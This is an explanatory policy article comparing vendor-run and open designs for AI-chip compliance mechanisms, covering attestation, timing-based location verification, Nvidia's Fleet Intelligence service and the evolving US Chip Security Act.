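# Who should control the compliance mechanisms built into AI chips: open designs and vendor control compared

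## What is a compliance mechanism in an AI chip, and which parts of it can be controlled?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), used by the thousand in data centres. A few companies, including Nvidia and AMD, design and sell them. A compliance mechanism is hardware, with its firmware and supporting software, that either provides proof that the chip's owner is following a rule or enforces the rule directly. The rule might concern the country where the chip may run, the size of the model it may help to train, or the date when permission to use it ends. The policy literature usually calls these mechanisms "hardware-enabled mechanisms". Similar mechanisms are common outside AI. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington,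 gives the example of the iPhone, which uses one to block unauthorised applications.

Interest in building compliance mechanisms into AI chips comes mainly from export controls. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers have kept evading the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Two reports published in January 2024 proposed policies based on existing chip security. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed that every high-performance data-centre chip have a security module that would block the chip unless it had valid firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. The other report, from the research institute RAND, proposed a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another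 but only slowly with anything outside, so that a buyer cannot easily join many groups into one large training cluster. Congress is now considering a Chip Security Act that would require location verification on advanced chips.

Any such mechanism needs somebody to run it. The vendor (the company that designs and sells the chip) can keep the design secret and operate the mechanism alone, or it can publish the design and give other parties a say in how the mechanism is run. There are many arrangements in between. Comparing them requires knowing the mechanism's parts, because control over one part can matter much more than control over another.

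### Secure boot and attestation

Firmware is low-level software that sits on the chip or its circuit board and runs before and beneath the operating system. The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks all other firmware before it runs. Both rely on digital signatures, which use a private number to produce each signature and a public number to check it. Nobody can feasibly work out the private number from the public one. A signing key is a private number used to authorise firmware or rules, so whoever holds it decides what the chip accepts.

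Secure boot prevents a chip from running firmware that lacks the right signature. In the factory, the manufacturer writes the vendor's public key, or a fingerprint of it, into permanent memory. The vendor keeps the matching signing key. Each time the chip powers on, a small program that nobody can rewrite after manufacture reads the first piece of firmware and computes its hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. It then uses the public key to check the vendor's signature on that hash. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way, until the whole stack is running; otherwise the chip stops. A counter that can only increase prevents the owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already had firmware verification and this rollback protection in 2024, according to CNAS's working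 paper, though probably not in a form that would withstand somebody with physical access to the chip.

Secure boot protects the chip from the wrong firmware, but it proves nothing to anyone elsewhere. For that the chip needs attestation, a signed statement about its own identity and the firmware it is running. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the core of the procedure, and with the usual safeguards added it runs as follows:

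1. The chip receives or generates its own key pair, ideally inside a dedicated security module. The private half, the device key, never leaves the chip. The vendor signs a certificate stating that the public half belongs to a genuine chip with a particular serial number.
2. A remote party, the verifier, sends the chip a fresh random number.
3. The root of trust measures the firmware, which means that it computes the firmware's hash.
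4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together with its device key, and sends back the result.
5. The verifier checks the vendor's certificate, then the chip's signature, then that the random number is the one it sent. Without the random number, an owner could record one good reply and play it back for years.
6. The verifier compares the measurement with a list of approved firmware.

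The vendor's signing key is different from a chip's device key. The signing key is kept outside the chip and is used to sign firmware for millions of chips, while each device key is stored inside one chip and identifies only that chip. Someone who steals a device key can impersonate one GPU, but someone who steals the signing key can write firmware that every GPU of that type will accept.

In attestation, a matching measurement shows which firmware the chip is running, but not whether that firmware does what its maker promises. If the vendor keeps the firmware secret, the verifier can learn, for example, that the chip runs version 5, but has to trust the vendor about what version 5 does.

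Much of this technology is already in chips that companies have sold. O'Gara and colleagues note that some compliance mechanisms need no change to the hardware, only new firmware or drivers that use secure boot and similar features. So a chip can gain a compliance mechanism after it has been sold, and whoever holds the signing key decides whether it does.

### Location verification

Location verification is the mechanism closest to wide use. GPS is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but its signals reach poorly into data centres. They can also be faked, and researchers have built a device that does this for about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The report recommends timing the chip's replies instead. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply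 with its device key, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

The method rests on a physical limit. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. If *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

*D* = 200 × *T*.

Suppose that a server in Tokyo gets a signed reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. A signal in fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond and had to go out and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of Tokyo. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 1,750 km away and would need at least 17.5 milliseconds for the round trip. If the reply had taken 20 milliseconds, the chip might still be next door to the server on a slow connection, but the measurement could not rule out Shanghai, because the possible area would extend 2,000 km from Tokyo. Each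 server's reply time gives a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

In practice, the circles are larger than necessary because internet traffic seldom travels in a straight line. IAPS traces a packet that travels 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, although the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. By the formula above, that detour alone adds more than 3,500 km to the radius.

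An owner can also add delay on purpose. This never shrinks a circle, but it can stretch one until it covers a permitted place as well as the real one. IAPS's report gives the example of a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, that is supposed to be about 100 km away in Gdansk, Poland. The remedy is a hard time limit, under which a chip that replies too slowly has not been shown to be outside the forbidden area, whatever the reason for the delay. Speeding replies up is harder. A privately leased fibre avoids congestion and detours, which would mislead a verifier that had calibrated its estimates on ordinary internet traffic. Only radio or satellite links could beat the limit for fibre itself. A cautious verifier can calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The Tokyo circle then grows to 1,500 km, and many chips that are where their owners say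 they are fail the test, perhaps more than half in IAPS's trials with real timings.

IAPS estimated that location checks are generally accurate to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and how many servers are nearby. In a small test reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), timing measurements on a rented cloud GPU ruled out 9 of 11 decoy data-centre sites around the world and accepted the true one.

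The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It puts the accuracy of timed replies at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, a figure that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) relays from the outlet Tech Times. That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, which leaves very little room for stray delay. This is accurate enough to tell Japan from China, but not to separate two neighbouring data centres. Timed replies also don't show who is using the chip, which matters when a customer in one country rents chips in another.

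The CSET researchers compared five families of methods, from video inspections to inventory software, and asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria, Feldgoise told Tavenner. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. That is a strong result about relative cost, although it depends on the range of assumptions in the scenarios. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

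Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reach a similar view by different reasoning. They rate timed replies and on-site inspections equally high for effectiveness, but consider only inspections invasive. They also describe a 2026 US indictment which alleges that smugglers used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A sticker is much easier to copy than a device key. But a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond to challenges, so timing shows little until somebody plugs the chip in. Avellar and Grunewald would use timed replies first and send inspectors when something looks odd.

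The weak point is the device key, which Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might extract. A computer in a permitted city could then sign replies on behalf of a chip far away, and the timing of the replies would match the permitted location. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

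### Operating licences and workload reports

Location verification only produces information, but a chip that requires an operating licence runs slowly or not at all without one. The licence is a message, signed by its issuer, that names a chip and states an allowance. The chip checks the signature and works until the allowance runs out. The allowance can be a period of time, which requires a clock that the owner cannot set back, or a quantity of computation, which requires a tamper-resistant meter. The chip must also record which licences it has used so that the owner cannot reuse them. O'Gara and colleagues call the scheme "offline licensing" and expect a regulatory authority to issue the licences. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* allowed for either the manufacturer or a regulator to issue them.

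CNAS's working paper stresses that a licence of this kind is not a switch for turning chips off at will, and it opposes such a switch. A chip with three months of allowance left will run for three months, whatever the issuer thinks of its owner. But the issuer can still stop the chip eventually by declining to renew the licence, so the length of the licence sets how quickly the issuer's decisions take effect.

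A licence can also restrict a chip without stopping it. In RAND's fixed set, the permitted connections are settled in advance. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version, the "adjustable cap". Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and blocks connections beyond a set number. A trusted entity, such as a regulator, can later change the number. An owner might get round the cap by sending data through the server's ordinary processor, which would be slower, or by training one model across several small clusters.

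The remaining kind of mechanism reports what the chip has been computing. O'Gara and colleagues divide it by how much the report reveals. In the simplest version, a meter counts operations and the chip signs the total. A more ambitious version classifies workloads, for instance as AI training or weather simulation, using patterns such as steady full use and the traffic between chips. The most demanding version would prove specific facts about a model or its training data, such as that the developer ran a required safety test, without showing the data to the verifier.

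Even for a simple count of operations, a verifier has to add up accurate reports from many chips and be sure that none is missing. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, would take about 3,000 years to reach that threshold, while 10,000 of them running at full speed would take less than four months. Developers could hide a large run by spreading it over several data centres or cloud providers, and could disguise its pattern with unnecessary computation.

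### Six points of control

In each of these mechanisms, control comes down to a handful of separate decisions, and different people can make them.

| Point of control | What its holder decides | In location verification, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What the mechanism can measure, report or block | Whether the chip can sign a timed reply |
| Manufacture | Whether the finished chip matches the design | Who could copy the device key in the factory |
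| Keys | Which firmware, licences and rules the chip accepts | Who certifies that a device key belongs to a real chip |
| Updates to firmware or rules | What the mechanism does after the sale | Whether a failed check leads to a warning or a shutdown |
| Data collected | What leaves the chip, who receives it and for how long | Who runs the servers and sees the results |
| Audit | Who may test the mechanism and publish the findings | Whether an outsider can repeat the measurement |

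Today the vendor could hold all six, apart from the physical work in the factory, but the technology doesn't require that. Avellar and Grunewald list three actors who could carry out the checks they describe: the exporting company, an independent auditor, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. Customers already use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, which is one way a vendor and a government can divide the task.

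Keys and updates deserve the closest attention, because they can undo decisions made at the other points. IAPS presents location verification as a way for owners to make checkable claims about their chips, with no scope for invasive monitoring. That is a fair description of the protocol, but only while the firmware stays the same. The same report mentions "region locking", in which a chip stops working if its location fails the check. On a suitable chip, the holder of the signing key could add such a lock with an update, even if the owner had agreed only to location verification.

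### Degrees of openness

An open design has published files that outsiders can inspect, but designs described as "open" disclose very different amounts. The least open designs publish only a specification, a document that sets out how the mechanism should behave. Outsiders can look for mistakes in the specification, and rival companies can build compatible versions, but nobody can tell from the document whether a given product follows it.

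If the vendor publishes the firmware's source code, and everyone who compiles it gets an identical result, an outsider can compute the firmware's hash and compare it with the measurement in a chip's attestation. "Version 5" then refers to code that people have read. This check still relies on the root of trust, which is partly made of circuits, to report the measurement accurately.

Publishing a chip's logic shows how its circuits store keys and check signatures. The logic is the code in which engineers describe what the hardware does at each tick of its clock. Publishing the physical layout goes further and shows the shapes that the factory prints on each layer of the chip. Anyone comparing a finished chip with its design under a microscope needs the layout, because the logic alone does not determine where each transistor goes.

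A vendor might publish all of these for the root of trust and nothing about the rest of the GPU. Caliptra, for example, is a project for a shared root of trust under the Open Compute Project, an industry consortium. CNAS's working paper describes it as an open-source specification for protecting chips at the hardware level, but it covers only one block of a much larger product. A more ambitious idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one version as a mutually trusted processor sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure.

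Shared decision-making is another kind of openness, which concerns who must agree to a change and has little to do with what outsiders can read. CNAS's working paper suggests that creating a licence could require the consent of several parties, both governments and companies. Such a rule could put a chip's keys under joint control even if its firmware were entirely secret. The cloud GPU test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* has an open audit because its certificate records which public measurements it used. A third party can fetch them and recalculate the location, regardless of what the chip's maker discloses about the firmware.

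A vendor can also publish its firmware, logic and layout but keep the only signing key. If an owner then reads the code, finds a flaw in the licence meter and writes a correction, the chip will reject the corrected firmware at the next start because the vendor hasn't signed it.

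## What does the manufacturer control today?

Nvidia is the main case here because its chips are at the centre of the smuggling dispute and it has decided to make some customers use a compliance mechanism that it built and runs. The company designs the chips, signs their firmware, certifies their identities and operates the service that checks them, while contractors manufacture the chips. Nvidia's monitoring software has been optional, but some customers will soon have to install it.

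### Firmware, keys and attestation

The root of trust in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs is a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The sequence it follows to start the GPU is public because driver developers need to know it. Other parts of the design are harder to learn about, and security researchers who studied how the GPUs protect confidential data had to piece the architecture together from experiments and scattered public documents.

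Nvidia owns no chip factories, so companies such as TSMC in Taiwan make the chips to its design. Each H100, the best-known Hopper chip, leaves production with its own private key burned into fuses, tiny circuit elements that the factory can write only once. Nvidia's certificate authority then issues a certificate for the matching public key, according to Edgeless Systems. Edgeless sells software for confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data even from whoever runs the server. The company says AMD's and Intel's processors for confidential computing get their identities in broadly the same way. Those are general-purpose server processors rather than AI chips, but the comparison suggests vendors normally certify their own products.

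Nvidia signs every component of the trusted firmware on an H100 running in confidential mode. An operator usually decides when to install an update, but can choose only among versions that Nvidia has approved.

Nvidia also supplies nearly everything a verifier needs to judge a chip's attestation. It certifies the device keys through its Device Identity Services and answers queries about whether a certificate is still valid. When Nvidia builds firmware, it produces the list of approved firmware measurements, called reference measurements, then signs them and hosts them on another service. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* for its attestation software describes how the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) receives the chip's evidence, fetches the right reference measurements and returns a signed verdict.

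Outsiders can replace only the last of these steps. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can check evidence from Nvidia GPUs locally instead of sending it to NRAS, which helps if NRAS is down. But the local verifier still gets its reference measurements and certificate status from Nvidia, so it can catch an error in Nvidia's comparison but not a false entry in the data Nvidia supplies.

Control over certificates gives Nvidia some power over chips it has already sold. If it revokes a GPU's certificate, attestation fails, and Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The chip doesn't switch off, so an owner who doesn't need attestation could keep using it, but a cloud company whose clients insist on attestation could not. Revocation is a sensible response to a stolen device key, but it would work just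 as well against an owner whom Nvidia, or a government with influence over it, wanted to cut off.

Nvidia also gets data from attestation. According to the privacy notice for its reference service, it collects IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity. An IP address shows location only roughly, and an owner can disguise it by routing traffic through another country. Even so, Nvidia could learn something about where its chips are from these checks alone.

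### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. Most of its functions help operators with maintenance, such as finding overheating chips, failing memory and idle machines. It is also useful for compliance because it keeps an inventory of GPUs, checks their attestation and records a location for each server.

The operator installs a small program, the agent, on every server that contains GPUs. To enrol a server, the operator creates a token in Nvidia's web portal. The agent exchanges the token for a credential and stores the addresses it will send data to, as Nvidia's *Usage* guide describes. It then collects readings from Nvidia's driver and management software and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's *Configuration* page lists default intervals of one minute for health data, one hour for the inventory and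 24 hours for attestation.

The health data include each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and utilisation, and readings from the server's CPU, disks and network. They don't include the customer's models or training data. But a minute-by-minute record of power and utilisation shows how heavily a customer is using its chips, which is commercially sensitive, and Nvidia receives this record while also being the customer's supplier. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, though customers can change the period.

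For attestation, the agent sends the GPU's signed firmware measurements to NRAS, and NRAS reports a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. The operator then sees the result on a dashboard, according to Nvidia's May 2026 launch post.

Only the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support this check. Fleet Intelligence also accepts Hopper chips and, since version 1.4, the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, but it collects only telemetry and inventory data from them. An H100 can attest in confidential mode, but Fleet Intelligence is built to attest GPUs running outside that mode.

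This matters for export controls because the first US restrictions, in 2022, covered the Ampere-generation A100 and the Hopper-generation H100. For those chips, Fleet Intelligence has a serial number reported by software on the server, without a signature from the GPU. An operator with full control of the server could alter that software to report chips that were no longer there. The inventory does distinguish these cases, since a server's integrity check can return "Verified", "Unverified" or "Unsupported", among other results. An auditor should treat an unsupported entry as the customer's own declaration.

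### How the service locates a chip

Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page lists the data a customer can download about each server, including its city, country, latitude and longitude, public and private IP addresses, GPU serial numbers, firmware versions and the result of the integrity check. The page does not explain how the service works out the coordinates.

Reuters first reported on the tool in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, Reuters' sources described a version of the timing method from section 1 that used Nvidia's own servers. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate chips. Nvidia now confirms that it can, but its description does not specify the method.

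The method affects how easily an operator could cheat. If the service looked up the public IP address in a database, an operator could evade the check by sending the agent's traffic through a relay in a permitted country, which the agent has an ordinary setting for. It would be harder to evade a timing check, but only if the GPU signed each timed reply with its own device key. Nvidia's list of attestation results covers identity, certificates and firmware, but not the timing of signed replies. The service may still measure that timing, but a customer or auditor can't tell from the report.

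Operators also assign each server to a "compute zone", usually representing a data centre or a country. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide says that the agent passes on this label when the operator enrols the server. The label is therefore the operator's own statement, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as a measured location.

A later version of the inventory report is harder to falsify because Nvidia now lets customers also draw the inventory from the server's management controller, a small computer on the circuit board that works independently of the main operating system. An operator who wanted to hide a missing GPU would then have to make both sources agree. But a customer who installs only the agent doesn't provide the second source.

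### What outsiders can check

Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. An outsider can confirm which readings the agent takes, how often it sends them and where they go. Outsiders can also test Nvidia's claim that the agent only reads data and cannot change how a GPU is configured. Operators can run the agent offline, write its output to a file and compare the file with what Nvidia says it collects.

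The same documentation shows that the operator can disable attestation with one setting, leave out the machine information with another, and remove the server from the service with a single command. This suits a maintenance tool, but compliance depends on somebody noticing that a server has stopped reporting and asking why. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe added features that would help with this. The dashboard shows the share of machines online over the previous ten days, and inventory reports still include machines that the service automatically removed for being offline.

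An open agent is also easy to modify, so the service can't assume that a server is running Nvidia's version. This does little harm to attestation, because NRAS checks a signature that the agent cannot forge. The telemetry is more exposed, because Nvidia describes a GPU signature for the attestation evidence but not for the power or utilisation readings, which a modified agent could falsify.

An outsider can learn from the agent's source code what Nvidia receives, but not what Nvidia does with it or how the GPU's firmware produces its responses to the agent's requests. Nvidia counts its management software, DCGM, among its open-source tools, yet installing the agent also requires a DCGM package marked "proprietary". Nvidia's cloud service calculates the location, determines when a machine counts as offline and stores the results, and its operators control who inside the company can see them.

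The signed inventory reports illustrate this limit. A customer can download an inventory with Nvidia's digital signature and give it to an auditor, who can check the signature with a free program. According to Nvidia's *Reports* page, a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced exactly this file and that nobody has altered it since. This stops a customer from editing a row before an audit, but the accuracy of the original row depends on the chip's evidence and Nvidia's calculations.

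Nvidia does not enter these signatures in a public transparency log, an append-only record that would let outsiders see every signature issued. It says that verification is still sound against the attacks it set out to prevent. That is reasonable if the concern is a dishonest customer, but if Nvidia itself signed an incorrect report, or two contradictory ones, there would be no public record in which to find the mistake.

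### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. The company presented it as a way to keep GPUs running and denied that its chips contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware pointed out that smugglers would not opt in, which limits the software's use for export enforcement. The service became generally available in May 2026 and remained optional.

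The first reported pressure on customers came in November 2026. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, 6 November) relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers could still decline and go without partner status.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia also promised to continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery and to apply new US rules on remote access to chips worldwide. It created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, and a national security team led by a vice president who reports to the chief executive.

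Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The figure is hard to interpret because, as Voltgrid News observed, the company did not say how many GPUs it has in the field. But it is smaller than Nvidia's own cloud fleet, which the company has described as hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and less than a quarter of the estimate of smuggled chips that Tavenner cites. Nvidia also did not say how many of the 100,000 are new enough to support attestation.

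According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia also did not say by when neoclouds must comply, which chip generations the rule covers, what the penalty is for refusing, or whether BIS will receive data outside an audit. How much the requirement can achieve depends on these details. For example, if it applied only to new purchases, it would not cover chips already in use.

The requirement does not cover US neoclouds or customers that buy GPUs for their own use. It also does not cover chips earlier in the supply chain, when server makers and resellers handle them before any neocloud can enrol them.

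Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the firm would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. He was more worried about the wider set of new US rules, which he said added a layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening. For an honest company, installing a free agent may well be easier than complying with those rules.

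### The case for vendor control

The main argument for leaving these mechanisms with Nvidia is practical. Its existing GPUs accept its signatures and carry identities it certified, and no outside body could take over those functions without its help. So a government that wants location checks on chips already in use will have to work with Nvidia. Nvidia already runs the service at no charge to customers, and it can draw on experience from its own fleet.

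Nvidia also knows the hardware better than anyone else. According to the release notes, an early version of Fleet Intelligence reported duplicate serial numbers for the GB200, a Blackwell product. An auditor who saw the same serial number on two chips might have suspected the sticker fraud described in section 1, although the cause was a software bug. Nvidia has the driver code, factory records and test machines to diagnose such a fault, and it could correct it without consulting another organisation.

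Speed matters even more when somebody finds a security flaw. One company that controls the firmware, the reference measurements and the signing key can write a fix, approve it and start rejecting the vulnerable version, while a group of companies and governments would have to agree on each step. Fleet Intelligence already compares enrolled servers with Nvidia's database of known vulnerabilities, so operators can learn which machines need an update. Owners still have to install the update, however quickly Nvidia releases it.

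Vendor control also gives legislators one company to question. If a chip designer, an open-source foundation, an auditor and a regulator each ran part of a mechanism, each could blame the others when it failed. With Nvidia in charge, the Senate could call its chief executive and ask what the company knew. This accountability is limited, however, because a company responsible for the tool is not necessarily responsible for smuggling. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

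Nvidia also has trade secrets to protect. Publishing all of its firmware and circuit designs could help competitors, including the Chinese chipmakers that the export controls aim to hold back. This is a reason to keep particular parts of the design private, but a much weaker reason for Nvidia to run the location service or sign the inventory reports. An independent body could do both without seeing how the GPU performs its calculations.

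### A seller that polices its own sales

Nvidia earns money when it sells a chip, even if the buyer later diverts it. If Fleet Intelligence shows that a large customer has lost track of its GPUs, Nvidia may have to stop supplying that customer and explain its earlier sales to the government. That gives Nvidia a reason not to investigate thoroughly. Without falsifying anything, it could set a generous limit on how long a server may go without reporting, or accept a weak explanation from the customer.

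Nvidia does have an incentive to prevent smuggling, because evidence that it is widespread could lead Congress to restrict exports much more severely, which would cost Nvidia far more than losing one customer. But the strength of this incentive depends on political attention. Nvidia announced its new requirement during a period of intense scrutiny, three days before Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee.

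The best-documented test of Nvidia's own policing concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought its chips. Martin reports that US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over alleged smuggling of GPUs into China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. According to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Huang said at the hearing on 3 December 2026 that the decision followed concerns from inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. He said Nvidia's staff had the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. The inspections count in Nvidia's favour, since it noticed something odd and gave up the sales.

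Nvidia's public statements are harder to defend. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang over earlier statements that the company had found no evidence of chips being diverted to China, and accused him of misleading investors and the public. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces her opening statement, in which she alleged that he had repeatedly lied. Huang denied it and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. At the same hearing, he accepted that computers containing Nvidia's chips are being smuggled into China.

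Warren's accusation and the suspicions about Megaspeed are still allegations. Huang's denials may have been sincere, but that doesn't settle who should run the checks. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would divert them. A company can meet that standard by failing to find out about diversion. Huang also wrote that recent media reports had raised additional questions about Megaspeed, and he promised that Nvidia would continue to investigate and would cooperate with government inquiries. So some of the questions Nvidia is now pursuing came from journalists, more than a year after its own inspectors became suspicious.

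The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could be entrusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Nvidia's changes only partly address his question. The chief compliance officer will have direct access to the board, which should make it harder to suppress a warning, but will also report to the chief executive, who is responsible for sales.

Fleet Intelligence could provide stronger evidence than an inspector's impression. The most useful check would be to compare the serial numbers of chips sold to a customer with those the customer has enrolled, then ask for the missing ones. Nvidia is well placed to do this because it has the enrolment records and, together with the server makers, can trace many of the sales. It would also be the first to see the result, and could decide how urgently to pursue a discrepancy at one of its largest customers.

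## What do governments require, and whom do they put in charge?

Nvidia set its Fleet Intelligence requirement itself and could relax it at any time, but Congress is now close to requiring some kind of check by law. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The text contains three bills on exports to China, including the Chip Security Act, according to the Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). The House Rules Committee was due to take up the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. The Chip Security Act was still a proposal that day, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half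 a century.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the other two bills. The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months, and also targets Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act is the one that would require checks on the location of exported chips.

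### How the Chip Security Act changed

The idea began with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. In May 2025, he described a bill that would require regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Ten days later, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which required only the tracking and left other mechanisms for later study. Foster is its co-lead, and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a companion bill.

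The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga then offered a further revision as an amendment, dated 28 June, to the House's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). These revisions weakened or delayed the bill's main duties.

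| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring the first mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| Duty to report suspected diversion or tampering | Yes | Yes | Only if the Commerce Secretary chooses to include it |
| First assessment of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
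| If the Secretary finds a further mechanism appropriate | Must require it | May require it | May require it |

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post comparing the first two versions, Rehman (2026) assumes that industry pressure produced the longer deadlines. The timing fits, since trade associations wrote to the committee to object in July 2025 and the one-year deadline appears in an amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published at the end of August. But the sponsors may have had other reasons to allow more time.

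One smaller change gives the Secretary more discretion. Under the March version, the first mechanisms had to be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June version, the Secretary had to require them only as far as was consistent with recommendations the Secretary would write.

The clauses described below come from the June amendment. The negotiators were free to change them, so the December text may differ in detail.

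### Which chips and which methods

The amendment covers chips, and computers containing them, in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware if their makers design or market them for data centres. So it excludes gaming cards, as well as ordinary server processors and network switches, which it exempts separately. The duty applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips in the United States are exempt. A chip already installed abroad seems to fall under the duty only when its owner re-exports or transfers it, although the Secretary could check its location under a separate power.

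Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted it to an arms-embargoed country, such as China, or to any other country the Secretary names. This term is broader than "compliance mechanism", because the amendment lists four kinds and two of them need no technology in the chip:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
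- periodic statements by a company that all its chips are accounted for;
- timed signals between the chip and a "trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone astray.

The company's statement, which the amendment calls an "attestation", is a declaration by people, not a chip's signature. A US company can use this method only if it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips from operation through disposal. That suits an American cloud provider with its own data centres abroad, but not Nvidia for chips it has sold, since the buyers run them. The Secretary can also accept statements from another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, which might include an independent auditor.

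The Secretary may set different methods for different regions and companies, so Commerce could accept paperwork from an American cloud company in Japan and demand timed signals from a neocloud in Malaysia. It could also accept inspections everywhere, and the Act would then take effect without new firmware. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, and that an owner who knows the date can move the evidence first. The amendment neither forbids nor requires surprise visits.

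If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the Secretary would have to report to Congress on the proposed mechanisms in July 2027. Draft regulations would follow by September and the final rule by December 2027. The first rule could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. This favours mechanisms that already run on existing chips, which in practice means vendor software. An open mechanism that still needed two years of engineering would have to wait for the later assessments.

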